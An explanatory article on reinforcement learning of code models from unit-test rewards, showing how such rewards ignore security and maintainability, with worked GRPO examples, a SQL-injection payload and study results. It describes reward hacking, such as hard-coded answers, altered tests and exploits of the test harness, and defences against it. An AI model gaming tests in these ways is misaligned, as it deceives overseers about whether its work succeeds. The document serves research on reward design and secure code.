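# What unit-test rewards miss: security, maintainability and resource use in code models trained by reinforcement learning

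## How code models are trained on test results, and what a test can observe

A code model is a large language model for writing software. It learns most of what it knows about programming by predicting the next fragment of text in huge collections of documents and source code. Developers then usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes programs, an automatic procedure gives each one a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write programs like the high-scoring ones.

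Code is scored mostly by testing it. A unit test is a short piece of code that calls a program with a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Tests suit training because a computer can run millions of them without anyone reading the program. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, describe the usual arrangement, in which a coding question comes with a set of tests and a program is rewarded if it passes them all and penalized if it fails any. They object that such rewards don't account for maintainability, security, reliability or performance. A test-only reward is one that depends only on how many functional tests a program passes.

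### The training loop

A round of training might start with a small task, such as writing a Python function that takes a person's name and returns that person's phone number from a database.

1. The training system gives the model the task description.
2. The model writes several programs, say four. They differ because the model picks each fragment of text at random, according to probabilities that it computes as it goes. Seen this way, as a probability distribution over programs for a given task, the model is called the policy.
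3. The system runs each program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage.
4. The system counts the tests that each program passes and turns the count into a reward.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the policy so that the better-rewarded programs become more probable.

The model then moves on to the next task, and training can involve a very large number of attempts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a figure of more than 100 million attempts in four weeks for the reinforcement learning of Beam, which covered mathematics and other domains as well as code.

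The simplest way to turn test results into a number is the pass rate. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, write it as

$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{f(\text{inp}_i) = \text{out}_i\}$$

where N is the number of tests, f is the program, and the term inside the sum equals 1 if the program returns the right output for input i and 0 if it does not. A program that passes two tests out of three gets 0.67. (Yao and colleagues combine this with a second reward for code quality.)

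A reward alone does not settle whether a program should become more or less likely, since 0.67 is a good result on a hard task and a poor one on an easy task. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, deals with this by comparing each program with the others that the model wrote for the same task. The result of the comparison is the program's advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

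Here G is the size of the group and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose the phone-number task has three tests. Two look up people who are in the database, and one looks up somebody who is not. Programs A and B pass all three. Program C searches the wrong column and never finds anybody, so it passes only the test where finding nobody is correct. Program D has a syntax error and does not run. The mean reward is 0.583 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

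| Program | Tests passed | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | +0.96 |
| B | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | +0.96 |
| C | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.58 |
| D | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | −1.35 |

Training makes a program more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The table uses the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the group size when computing the standard deviation. Dividing by one less than the group size would give A and B advantages of +0.83.

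Dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages on tasks where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. With an all-or-nothing reward, a passing program's advantage is about +2.65 if it is the only one in a group of eight to pass, and +1 if four pass. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, as Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *LEGO-RL*. A group consisting only of programs A and B would therefore not change the policy, however much the two programs differed in other ways.

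The update works on tokens, the fragments of text that make up the model's output. For each token, the algorithm divides its probability under the new policy by its probability under the policy that generated the program, then multiplies that ratio by the program's advantage. It adjusts the model's parameters to raise the total across tokens. Limits on the ratio keep each step small; Robeyns and Aitchison set the limits at 0.8 and 1.28. Every token in a program carries the same advantage, so if program A contains a clever line and a dangerous one, the tokens in both lines get +0.96.

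### From short functions to whole repositories

Some early work rewarded a model when its code compiled. *CodeRL* (2022) went further and rewarded code that passed unit tests, according to *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023). *RLTF* (2023), short for reinforcement learning from unit test feedback, also trains on test results. The DeepSeekMath paper introduced GRPO for mathematics, and DeepSeek-R1 later applied it at larger scale to reasoning in general, according to *OR Else* (2026). The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) finds research turning towards reinforcement learning and software engineering agents from 2025 on.

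An agent of this kind works inside a repository, the full set of files that make up a software project, rather than writing a single function. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an episode on SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent issues commands one at a time, and gets the output of each, until it submits a change. The project's test suite then runs, and the reward is 1 if the suite passes and 0 if it does not. Du and colleagues formalise the task as a problem statement, a repository and a verifier, the program that runs the tests and returns the verdict. The whole episode gets one reward at the end. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) objects that a single advantage for the episode gives the same credit to the step that located the bug and to a later edit that broke the repair.

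Reflection AI describes using software agents to build such tasks in quantity. The agents take a past change to a real project, rebuild the project as it stood before the change, and write a verifier. The verifier must fail on the old version and pass on the new one (fail-to-pass), and it must reject changes that break existing behavior (pass-to-pass). For other tasks, an agent removes a feature from a working project, and the model must restore it. Hidden integration tests, which exercise several parts of the software together, check whether the model has succeeded. Across all domains, including code, Reflection AI filtered several million candidate tasks down to nearly one million, and the median attempt took about 12 minutes.

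Beam's reward combines test results with a penalty on the length of the model's responses, and a second model examines passing submissions for signs of cheating. But the tests still determine whether a change counts as correct.

### Functional and non-functional properties

Software engineers have standard terms for what tests do and do not cover. The international standard ISO/IEC 25010 (2023) divides the quality of a software product into nine characteristics. One of them, functional suitability, is whether the product provides the functions its users need. It includes functional correctness, which means accurate results "when used by intended users". arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010*, a summary for software architects, lists the other eight: performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. Loosely, a non-functional property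 is any quality of a program other than whether it returns the right results.

Three of these matter most for code models. Security, in the standard's wording as arc42 reproduces it, covers protecting data from people without the right to it and defending against "attack patterns by malicious actors". Maintainability is the capability of a product to be modified "with effectiveness and efficiency" by the people responsible for maintaining it. Resource utilization, a part of performance efficiency, means using no more than a specified amount of memory, processor time and similar resources. Because the standard's wording refers to intended users, and an attacker is not one of them, a program can be functionally correct under the standard and still be easy to attack.

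The distinction matters more now that test results have improved. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the leading system on SWE-bench Verified, the most cited version of that benchmark, had reached 97% by September 2026, and observes that when nearly everything passes, the tests no longer show which code is better. OpenAI had stopped using SWE-bench Verified that February because of growing contamination, meaning that benchmark material was turning up in models' training data.

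### Two programs with the same reward

Programs A and B from the phone-number task show how wide the gap can be. Both build a query in SQL, the standard language for databases.

```python
# Program A
def find_phone(db, name):
    query = "SELECT phone FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()

# Program B
def find_phone(db, name):
    query = "SELECT phone FROM users WHERE name = ?"
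    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
```

Program A pastes the name into the query text. Program B uses a question mark as a placeholder and passes the name to the database separately. Programmers call this a parameterized query. The first three rows below are the tests, and the last is an input an attacker might type.

| Input | Right answer | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
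| `alice` | Alice's number | Alice's number | Alice's number |
| `bob` | Bob's number | Bob's number | Bob's number |
| `carol` (not in the database) | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| `' OR '1'='1` | nothing | every number in the table | nothing |

In program A, the quotation mark at the start of the hostile input closes the quotation that the programmer opened, and the rest of the input becomes part of the command. The database then looks for rows where the name is empty or where 1 equals 1. The second condition is true for every row, so the query returns everybody's phone number. Program B treats the same string as a name, which matches nobody. This attack is called SQL injection. In real systems it can do much more harm than leaking phone numbers, because an attacker may be able to run any SQL statements they choose.

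Both programs earn a reward of 1.00 and an advantage of +0.96. Nothing in the update favours B.

An ordinary surname would also have distinguished the programs, because program A crashes on the quotation mark in O'Brien. There is no sharp line between functional and security faults, so a thorough functional test suite will catch some security faults by luck. The three tests above are reasonable for this task, but they miss the problem.

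A static analyser, a tool that looks for defects in source code without executing it, can find the flaw in program A. Yao and colleagues built one that traces how data moves through a program, from places where outside input enters to places where it could do harm, such as the call that executes a database query. If it finds a path between the two with no safeguard, it reports a vulnerability. Of the two programs, only A has such a path. Robeyns and Aitchison combine several other analysers, including Bandit, which flags unsafe system calls and passwords left in the code, Mypy, which checks that data types are consistent, Vulture, which finds unused code, and Radon, which measures how complex the logic is.

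Analysers commonly label a finding with an entry from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of types of software weakness. SQL injection, for example, is CWE-89. Because the entries describe kinds of mistake rather than individual incidents, researchers can use them to count how many kinds of weakness a detector covers; Yao and colleagues' detector covers 18.

### Why a property escapes a test

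Program A passed its tests because none of them used the input that triggers the fault. A test suite contains a finite number of inputs, usually chosen with ordinary use in mind, and ISO/IEC (2026) states in a draft vocabulary for its quality standards that "testing cannot find all faults". Adding the missing input would expose this kind of fault, but it is hard to know which input to add. Yao and colleagues argue that unit tests for vulnerabilities have limited coverage and are expensive to write for each new problem.

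A test can use the right kind of input and still miss harms that appear only later or at scale. Robeyns and Aitchison give the example of a quadratic algorithm used where a linear one is available. With ten items, the quadratic algorithm takes about a hundred steps, too few to affect a test result, but with a million items it takes about a trillion. A short test can also miss a program that never closes the files it opens, because the operating system cleans up when the test ends. To catch either fault, a test would have to run long enough or use enough data, and someone would have to set a limit on time or memory. Correctness tests generally meet neither condition.

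In the remaining case, the property belongs to the program's text rather than its behaviour. If someone gives the variables in program B misleading names, pastes in a block of code that does nothing, or deletes every comment, no input will expose the change as long as the function still returns the same phone numbers. A person who has to modify the program later will notice it quickly.

Test designers try to write tests that don't depend on how the code is written. Reflection AI discards tasks whose tests reject some reasonable implementations, because a model should not lose reward for solving a problem differently from the original programmer. This is sound practice for measuring correctness, but the better a test suite meets this standard, the less the reward depends on how the model wrote the program.

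The draft of standard 25023 (ISO/IEC, 2026), on measuring product quality, makes nearly the same distinctions. It separates measures of static properties, which people can take from source code by inspection or with tools, from measures of behaviour during execution, and both from measures of quality in real or simulated use. A unit test measures behaviour during execution. The categories overlap in practice, since the flaw in program A is visible in its text as well as in its behaviour under attack, but they are a fair guide to what could fill each gap. Further inputs could check untested behaviour, heavier or longer runs could reveal harm that builds up, and some way of examining the code itself could cover everything else.

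None of this is cheating, although the two are easy to run together. Here is a program that cheats:

```python
# Program E
def find_phone(db, name):
    answers = {"alice": [("555-0101",)], "bob": [("555-0102",)]}
    return answers.get(name, [])
```

It passes all three tests without ever consulting the database, so it fails on an ordinary request for the number of a person newly added to the table. Reflection AI lists hard-coded answers of this kind alongside altered tests and exploits of the software that runs the tests. To counter them, it evaluates the submitted change in a separate environment and gives zero reward to any submission that the second model classifies as a successful hack. Du and colleagues hide the repository's history from the agent and restrict its access to the network.

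These defences make a passing result better evidence that the program does what the task asked for. Program A would presumably keep its reward under all of them, because it does look people up in the database and the task did not require it to do so safely.

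## How training on tests alone changes properties it does not score

A test-only reward gives programs A and B the same score, but the trained model might still write A more often than before, less often, or in the same proportion. The outcome depends on how training divides probability among programs that pass every test. An idealized version of the training update gives an exact answer, and a few real training runs show how well that answer holds in practice.

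### The ideal update

Suppose the policy gives program y the probability p(y) on some task, and each update multiplies that probability by exp(ηr(y)), where r is the reward and η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to one again:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)}}{\sum_{y'}p(y')\,e^{\eta r(y')}}$$

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this rule with GRPO's advantage in place of the reward. The rule is the update that maximizes the average advantage minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Using the advantage doesn't change the argument here, because subtracting the group's mean reward multiplies every program's weight by the same factor, which cancels in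 the division, and dividing by the standard deviation only changes the size of the step.

Now let q(y) be a property that the reward ignores, say 1 if the program is secure and 0 if it is not. The average of q over the policy is then the secure rate, the chance that a program from this model is secure. Differentiating that average with respect to η gives

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}[q]=\mathbb{E}[qr]-\mathbb{E}[q]\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\operatorname{Cov}(q,r)$$

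An unscored property increases if it tends to accompany high reward, decreases if it tends to accompany low reward, and does not change if the two are uncorrelated. The Price equation in evolutionary biology describes the same relation, with selection changing the average of a trait at a rate equal to the trait's covariance with fitness. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) applies the equation to learning algorithms.

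With a pass/fail reward the covariance takes a simple form. Write π for the pass rate, s for the secure share of passing programs, and f for the secure share of failing programs. Then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(q,r)=\pi(1-\pi)(s-f)$$

The secure rate therefore falls whenever failing programs are secure more often than passing ones. That can easily happen, because an attacker can't inject anything into a database if the program crashes before reaching it.

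The secure share of passing programs, s, does not change, because every passing program gets the same multiplier and the ratio between any two of them stays the same. Suppose a model writes 100 programs for the phone-number task. Forty pass, of which 10 use a parameterized query and 30 paste the name into the query text. Sixty fail, half of them secure. Suppose also that each update triples the weight of a passing program, a far bigger step than in real training.

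| | Pass, secure | Pass, insecure | Fail, secure | Fail, insecure | Pass rate | Secure rate | Secure share of passing programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| One update | 30 | 90 | 30 | 30 | 67% | 33% | 25% |
| Two updates | 90 | 270 | 30 | 30 | 86% | 29% | 25% |
| Limit | | | | | 100% | 25% | 25% |

The initial covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.25 − 0.50) = −0.06, so a more realistic step of η = 0.1 would lower the secure rate by about 0.6 percentage points, from 40.0% to 39.4%.

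The secure rate drops from 40% to 25%, which on its own suggests that training made the model less secure. Among programs that pass their tests, the chance that any one is insecure stays the same, but many more programs pass. Out of every 100 attempts, the number that pass and are insecure therefore rises from 30 to 75. For this reason it helps to look at the secure share of passing programs, which is the joint pass rate divided by the functional pass rate, alongside the secure rate.

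Two theoretical papers on the algorithms in use find that the optimal policy keeps the starting model's relative probabilities among passing outputs. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives the policy that GRPO would reach at each round with a pass/fail reward and a KL penalty tying it to the starting model. This policy multiplies the starting probability of every passing output by one factor and that of every failing output by another. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as the penalty's weight shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches the starting model conditioned on passing, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. Sampling from the starting model and discarding the failures would give the same distribution. Both results describe an optimum over all possible probability distributions, and Mroueh explicitly assumes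 that the model is flexible enough to represent any of them.

### Averages over many tasks

The prediction applies to each task separately. A benchmark's average over many tasks can change even if nothing changes within any of them.

Training can change the overall share of passing programs that are secure even if that share stays the same on every task, because it changes how many of the passing programs come from each task. Suppose the starting model passes an easy task 80% of the time and a hard task 5% of the time, and that 75% of the passing programs are secure on the easy task and 20% on the hard one. Nearly all the passing programs come from the easy task, so the combined secure share is 72%. If training raises the pass rate to 95% on both tasks and leaves the secure share on each unchanged, half of the passing programs come from the hard task and the combined share falls to 47.5%.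 The combined share would have risen if the hard task had been the safer one.

How fast this happens depends on how hard the tasks are. In Rad and colleagues' analysis of plain GRPO, the change per step in a task's pass rate π is proportional to [π(1 − π)]^1.5, which is largest when the model succeeds half the time. By that formula, a task with a 5% pass rate improves about 12 times more slowly than one with a 50% pass rate. Hard tasks therefore start contributing late, and the combined share can keep drifting well into a run. A task that the model never solves produces no rewarded programs, so it cannot contribute through its own reward.

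To distinguish this from a real change in how the model writes code, an experimenter needs results for each task, or at least an upper bound on how many tasks could have entered or left the pool.

### Why real training can depart from the ideal

The ideal update adjusts each program's probability separately. But a language model computes all its probabilities from one set of parameters and learns only from the programs it samples, which can cause several problems.

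The best-studied is a tendency for common answers to crowd out rare ones. A plain policy gradient, without the KL penalty, reinforces a program each time the program turns up in a sample, so one that turns up three times as often gets three times the push. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, express this as a formula for the ratio between any two outcomes i and j:

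$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

Here a is the advantage, the outcome's reward minus the average reward. In the phone-number example, passing programs with pasted queries count as one outcome, with probability 0.3, and those with parameterized queries as another, with probability 0.1. Both have an advantage of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The right-hand side is 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the ratio of pasted to parameterized queries grows. As the gap in probability widens, the process speeds up. The ideal update has no probabilities on the right-hand side, so the two advantages cancel and the ratio stays at three to one.

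Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion for GRPO. They group programs into modes, meaning recurrent ways of solving a task, and find that the correct mode with the highest starting probability eventually takes over. Under both analyses, the effect on security depends on which correct solutions the model initially prefers. If it starts out preferring parameterized queries, crowding out should make its passing programs more secure.

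Experiments outside secure coding support this. Sinha and colleagues used GRPO to train a policy to move around a two-dimensional grid with four equally good destinations, and the policy put most of its probability on one of them. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the group, the policy covered all four. They also ran tests on molecule design and on problems with several valid hypotheses. Rad and colleagues trained models on Python tasks to test how errors in the reward affect accuracy, but they offer a mathematical argument, not an experiment, for the takeover by one correct mode. Dymetman also cites several studies in which models trained on pass/fail rewards lost variety. Their accuracy on a single attempt improved, but the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds fell, sometimes below that of the starting model.

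A KL penalty does not necessarily prevent this. Dymetman argues that a real model cannot reproduce the filtered model exactly, so training selects among imperfect approximations, and with a weak penalty it selects by pass rate. In a small example with five possible outputs, three are valid, and the filtered model would give them probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%. One candidate policy keeps almost exactly those proportions and is valid 93% of the time. Another puts 88% on the third output and 5% on each of the other two valid ones, and is valid 98% of the time. Once the penalty is small enough, the second candidate scores better on the training objective. If the first two outputs were secure programs and the third were not, the secure share of valid outputs would be 64% in the filtered model and about 10% in the second candidate.

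Small groups add randomness to training. If 10% of a model's programs pass and use a parameterized query, a group of eight contains no such program 43% of the time, and in those rounds any positive advantage goes only to programs with pasted queries. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in a small population, and calculate that the fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size. Because drift has no consistent direction, it should largely average out over hundreds of unrelated tasks.

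The tasks are not unrelated, though, because they share the model's parameters. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, give a way to measure the connection. For each answer they take the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the answer more likely. The product of two answers' gradients,

$$K_{ij}=U_i^{\top}U_j$$

tells how much reinforcing answer j changes the probability of answer i. If K is positive, the second answer becomes more likely too. On a set of mathematics problems, they found that K was much more positive for two correct solutions by the same method than for solutions by different methods, where it was weak or negative. They also trained models from the Qwen and Phi families with five versions of the training algorithm. In each case accuracy eventually dropped sharply, and they trace the drop to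 one strategy crowding out the rest.

Huang and colleagues define K for answers to the same problem, but the algebra is the same for answers to different problems. If reinforcing a pasted query in one task makes pasted queries more likely in the next, then hundreds of database tasks behave less like independent trials and more like one long trial. A chance preference for one kind of query early in training could then spread to every task. This spread is an inference, since their measurements cover methods of solving mathematics problems, not secure coding habits.

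These papers leave two further explanations untested, one of which concerns partial credit. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives the usual reason for using it, which is that models often write valid code that still fails some test, so an all-or-nothing reward gives them little to learn from. In the ideal update, partial credit does not change the share of fully passing programs that are secure, because they all still earn the maximum. It does change which failing programs become more common, and in a real model, habits learned from partly correct programs carry over to fully correct ones. Suppose a program that crashes loses a point and one that runs but returns some wrong answers earns a third of a point. A parameterized query with too few placeholders crashes, while a query that pastes values into its string but has the wrong search condition runs and may pass a test or two. A model still learning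 both methods would be rewarded more for pasting, although a misplaced quotation mark can crash the pasted version as well.

Secure code may also be harder to get right. Say half of a model's programs use parameterized queries and pass 50% of the time, while the other half use pasted queries and pass 90% of the time. The overall pass rate is 70%, and 36% of passing programs are secure. In a small ideal training step of size η, the model writes fewer parameterized programs, which changes the logarithm of their probability by (0.5 − 0.7)η = −0.2η. Those it still writes pass more often, which adds (1 − 0.5)η = 0.5η, so the net change for passing parameterized programs is +0.3η. For pasted queries, the two effects are +0.2η and +0.1η, which also add up to +0.3η, so the secure share of passing programs stays at 36%.

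The share of secure queries stays the same only if the model learns to repair its parameterized queries at exactly the right speed. Switching to another query style may well be easier to learn, because it means changing only a few tokens near the start of the query, whereas repair means getting many details right. If the model learns to switch faster than it learns to repair, the secure share falls. Secure code that is longer because it checks its inputs would be at a similar disadvantage wherever training penalizes length or cuts off long answers.

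### What happened in REAL's test-only runs

The most direct evidence comes from REAL, the training framework of Yao and colleagues. They trained models with their combined reward and also with test results alone, keeping everything else the same. All were open Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO descends. PPO estimates each program's advantage with a second, learned model instead of comparing programs within a group. The test-only reward was the fraction of tests passed, or −1 if the program did not run.

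The researchers trained and tested models on three sets of Python tasks. SafeSQL, which they built with the help of GPT-4.1, consists of database tasks with a risk of SQL injection. SecCodePLT+ covers 17 kinds of weakness from the CWE catalogue. APPS+ contains algorithmic problems and was used to study maintainability. For these problems, the quality check covers faults such as missing or inconsistent type annotations, which state what kind of data a function takes and returns.

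Yao and colleagues report the first three rates in the table below, before and after test-only training. The last column is calculated here from their figures by dividing the joint pass rate by the functional pass rate. It gives the share of programs passing the functional tests that are also secure (SafeSQL and SecCodePLT+) or that also pass the maintainability check (APPS+).

| Tasks | Model size | Pass functional tests | Pass quality check | Pass both | Share of passing programs that pass quality check |
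|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSQL | 0.5B | 41.2% → 77.6% | 54.1% → 4.7% | 20.0% → 2.4% | 48.6% → 3.0% |
| SafeSQL | 3B | 60.0% → 85.9% | 45.9% → 8.2% | 27.1% → 5.9% | 45.1% → 6.8% |
| SafeSQL | 7B | 64.7% → 87.1% | 88.2% → 5.9% | 58.8% → 3.5% | 90.9% → 4.1% |
| SecCodePLT+ | 0.5B | 12.8% → 73.2% | 36.0% → 14.0% | 3.7% → 8.5% | 28.6% → 11.7% |
| SecCodePLT+ | 3B | 28.0% → 76.8% | 33.5% → 28.0% | 11.0% → 20.7% | 39.1% → 27.0% |
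| SecCodePLT+ | 7B | 29.9% → 78.0% | 39.0% → 34.8% | 11.0% → 28.7% | 36.7% → 36.7% |
| APPS+ | 0.5B | 19.7% → 25.0% | 21.8% → 17.3% | 5.0% → 7.5% | 25.5% → 30.0% |
| APPS+ | 3B | 49.9% → 56.1% | 14.1% → 14.6% | 9.8% → 11.4% | 19.7% → 20.3% |
| APPS+ | 7B | 59.0% → 66.7% | 15.8% → 15.0% | 10.8% → 12.1% | 18.3% → 18.2% |

The ideal prediction fits the APPS+ results well, since the share barely moves at 3B and 7B and the rise at 0.5B is within the range of chance. It also holds on SecCodePLT+ at 7B, where the share is 36.7% before and after training even though the model passes more than twice as many tasks. Test-only training therefore increased the proportion of tasks with code that both works and is secure from 11% to 29%. The smaller models' shares on SecCodePLT+ fell, but the starting figures rest on few programs. At 0.5B, only 21 programs passed before training, six of them securely. Neither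 drop is clearly larger than chance would produce, and a change in the mix of solvable tasks could also explain them.

On SafeSQL, the 7B model's functional pass rate rose from 65% to 87%, while its secure rate fell from 88% to 6% and the secure share of its passing programs fell from 91% to 4%. After training, fewer than one in 14 passing programs were secure at all three model sizes.

A change in which tasks the model solved cannot explain this. Of the 85 tasks in the SafeSQL test set, the 7B model solved 50 with secure code before training (counts are converted from the percentages). After training it failed only 11 tasks, so it still passed at least 39 of those 50. Only three of its passing programs were secure, so on at least 36 tasks the model went from a secure working program to an insecure one that still worked.

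The covariance does not help either. Of the 75 secure programs that the 7B model wrote before training, 50 (67%) passed the tests. Of the 10 insecure ones, five passed. If anything, secure programs were more likely to pass, and the ideal update would have raised the secure rate from 88% to about 90%.

The majority rule fits the two smaller models fairly well, since a little over half of their passing programs were insecure to begin with. Its prediction is wrong for the 7B model, which started with 50 secure passing programs and five insecure ones. The rule could hold for that model only if the insecure programs shared a single form that was more common than any one variant of the secure programs. That seems unlikely with so few insecure programs and with the programs spread over different tasks.

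Among the 7B model's failing programs, 25 of 30 were secure before training and only two of 11 were afterwards. Selection among passing programs would not explain this change in the failing ones, so the model seems to have changed how it writes database queries in general. Shared parameters could produce such a change, especially on SafeSQL, where nearly every task presents the same choice between pasting a value into a query and passing it separately. The 339 training tasks also grew out of a set of seed programs, so they probably resemble one another. SecCodePLT+ spreads its tasks over 17 weaknesses, so they have no single coding habit in common for training to change.

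That would explain why the change was so complete, but not why it went towards pasting. Chance early in the run may have set the direction, although it would have had to do so in the same way at all three sizes. The −1 penalty for crashes or the greater difficulty of writing correct parameterized queries could also explain it. Choosing between these explanations would require data on how often each style crashed, and what partial credit it earned, in the first few hundred updates.

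The figures themselves also warrant caution, because Yao and colleagues designed their security detector to catch as many vulnerabilities as possible, even if it raised some false alarms. It uses conservative rules of thumb to decide whether a program has made its input safe. If test-only training led the model to use a legitimate safeguard that these rules don't recognize, the detector would count the new programs as vulnerable. This is very unlikely to explain the whole fall from 88% to 6%, but it could explain part of it. Running injection attacks against the programs would give a better figure.

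The test sets are also small, with 85 tasks in SafeSQL, 164 in SecCodePLT+ and 519 in APPS+. This hardly matters for SafeSQL, because the effect is so large, but it matters more for results that show no change. On SecCodePLT+ at 7B, 18 of the 49 programs that passed before training were secure, which is compatible with a true share from about 25% to 51%, so it is partly luck that the share was exactly 36.7% both before and after training. The APPS+ result at 7B is firmer, with a range of about 14% to 23%. An average can also stay stable while results on different tasks change in opposite directions, which only per-task results would show.

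Finally, all nine rows come from one family of models, and the table gives a single figure for each condition, without the variation across repeated training runs. If chance events early in training can push a model toward one behavior or another, a second run with a different random seed might produce a different result. SafeSQL shows that test-only training can remove a secure habit that a model already had, but other experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

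### Other comparisons before and after training

Few experiments measure security before and after training on tests alone. Many studies of secure code generation include a security term in every reward they try. For instance, *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) trains the 3B and 7B Qwen2.5-Coder models, two of the three that Yao and colleagues used, with GRPO under six rewards. Each reward gives half its weight to unit tests and half to some measure of security, so the results cannot confirm or contradict the SafeSQL collapse.

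*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) comes closer to answering this question, because it includes a run without the security reward. The untrained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B produced secure code on 47.6% of tasks, averaged over two security benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with the full reward raised this to 54.0%. Without the vulnerability reward, it stayed nearly flat at 48.1%, while the functionality score rose from 57.3% to 59.7%. This result does not support the idea that reinforcement learning harms security merely by optimizing for something else. However, the remaining reward gave credit for correct formatting and for staying close to the starting model's own program in length and structure, rather than for passing unit tests. Staying close to that program would tend to preserve whatever secure or insecure coding patterns the model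 already had.

The closest test of the prediction itself concerns a different unscored property. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models on MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each, then checked the rewarded programs against MBPP+, which adds about 105 tests per task. Some programs pass the first set and fail the second. They receive the same reward as correct programs, just as program A receives the same reward as program B. Under the ideal update, their share of the programs that pass the MBPP tests should stay constant on each task.

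Zhang fixed the main hypotheses in advance and trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from three families. Each was trained with GRPO on 250 tasks for 400 steps, using groups of eight programs and five random seeds. Zhang used no KL penalty, which favoured crowding out. In samples from the untrained Qwen model, 15.3% of the programs that passed MBPP failed the extra tests. During training, this share was 14.5% in the first quarter of the run and 15.2% in the last, a difference that Zhang could not distinguish from zero. The share was also flat in the Llama model and declined slightly in the DeepSeek model. Zhang also found no growth when training continued to 800 steps.

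The prediction also held fairly well for individual tasks. The untrained and trained Qwen models tended to get wrong programs past the tests most often on the same tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Zhang examined 11 recurrent errors across the three families. For 9 of them, among programs that passed the original tests, the untrained models produced the characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained ones did.

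This happened even though the reward sometimes favored wrong programs. In about 12% of the Qwen groups that contained a passing program, every passing program failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantage went to programs that failed them. There was also no sign of one wrong program becoming dominant. The 55 wrong programs that Zhang confirmed for the most common recurrent error were all different.

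These were small models and short runs, and Zhang makes no claim about larger ones. The measurement is also noisy. Only about half of the programs that failed the extra tests in the Qwen runs were definitely wrong, and many of the rest failed because of faults in the extra tests or mismatched conventions. The contrast with SafeSQL is still informative, because the same insecure habit works on every SafeSQL task, while the mistakes that MBPP's tests miss differ from task to task (a mishandled empty list or a wrong rounding rule, for example), so reinforcing one does little to encourage another. A direct test would be to train one model on database tasks alone and another on the same tasks mixed with many unrelated ones, using several random seeds for each, and compare how many of their passing queries are open to injection.

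## How often working code from coding agents is insecure

The models in REAL's test-only runs were small and wrote short programs. Much stronger models now work as agents on whole projects, and several groups have run functional and security tests on the code these agents write to measure how much of the working code is insecure. Because these studies test finished models, they can't separate the effect of the reward from the effects of the rest of training.

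### How SusVibes and BaxBench test security

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called SusVibes. (Vibe coding means describing software to an AI agent and accepting the code it writes with little review.) They started with more than 20,000 commits, or recorded changes, that fixed vulnerabilities in open-source projects. They kept the commits to Python projects that also changed the tests, and turned them into tasks in four steps.

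1. The researchers go back to the version of the project just before the fix, where the feature works but is vulnerable.
2. One AI agent deletes the feature's code. Another writes a request for the feature that describes what it should do and leaves out the security problem.
3. The tests that the project already had become the functional suite, and those that came with the fix become the security suite.
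4. The researchers run the suites on three versions of the project. The version without the feature must fail both, the vulnerable version must pass only the functional suite, and the repaired version must pass both.

This produced 186 tasks covering 79 types of weakness. The average project has 236,000 lines of code, and the average task has 67 functional tests and 3.5 security tests. A developer's security test can reject a secure solution because it is written differently, so the researchers checked every security test by hand and revised the ones that rejected such solutions.

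In one task, taken from the Python web framework Django, the agent has to write the function that checks a password against the stored record. When an account has no usable password, the secure version runs a dummy check that takes about as long as a real one. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a version that returned immediately in that case. It still gave the right results, so it passed the functional tests, but an attacker could work out which usernames existed by timing the responses.

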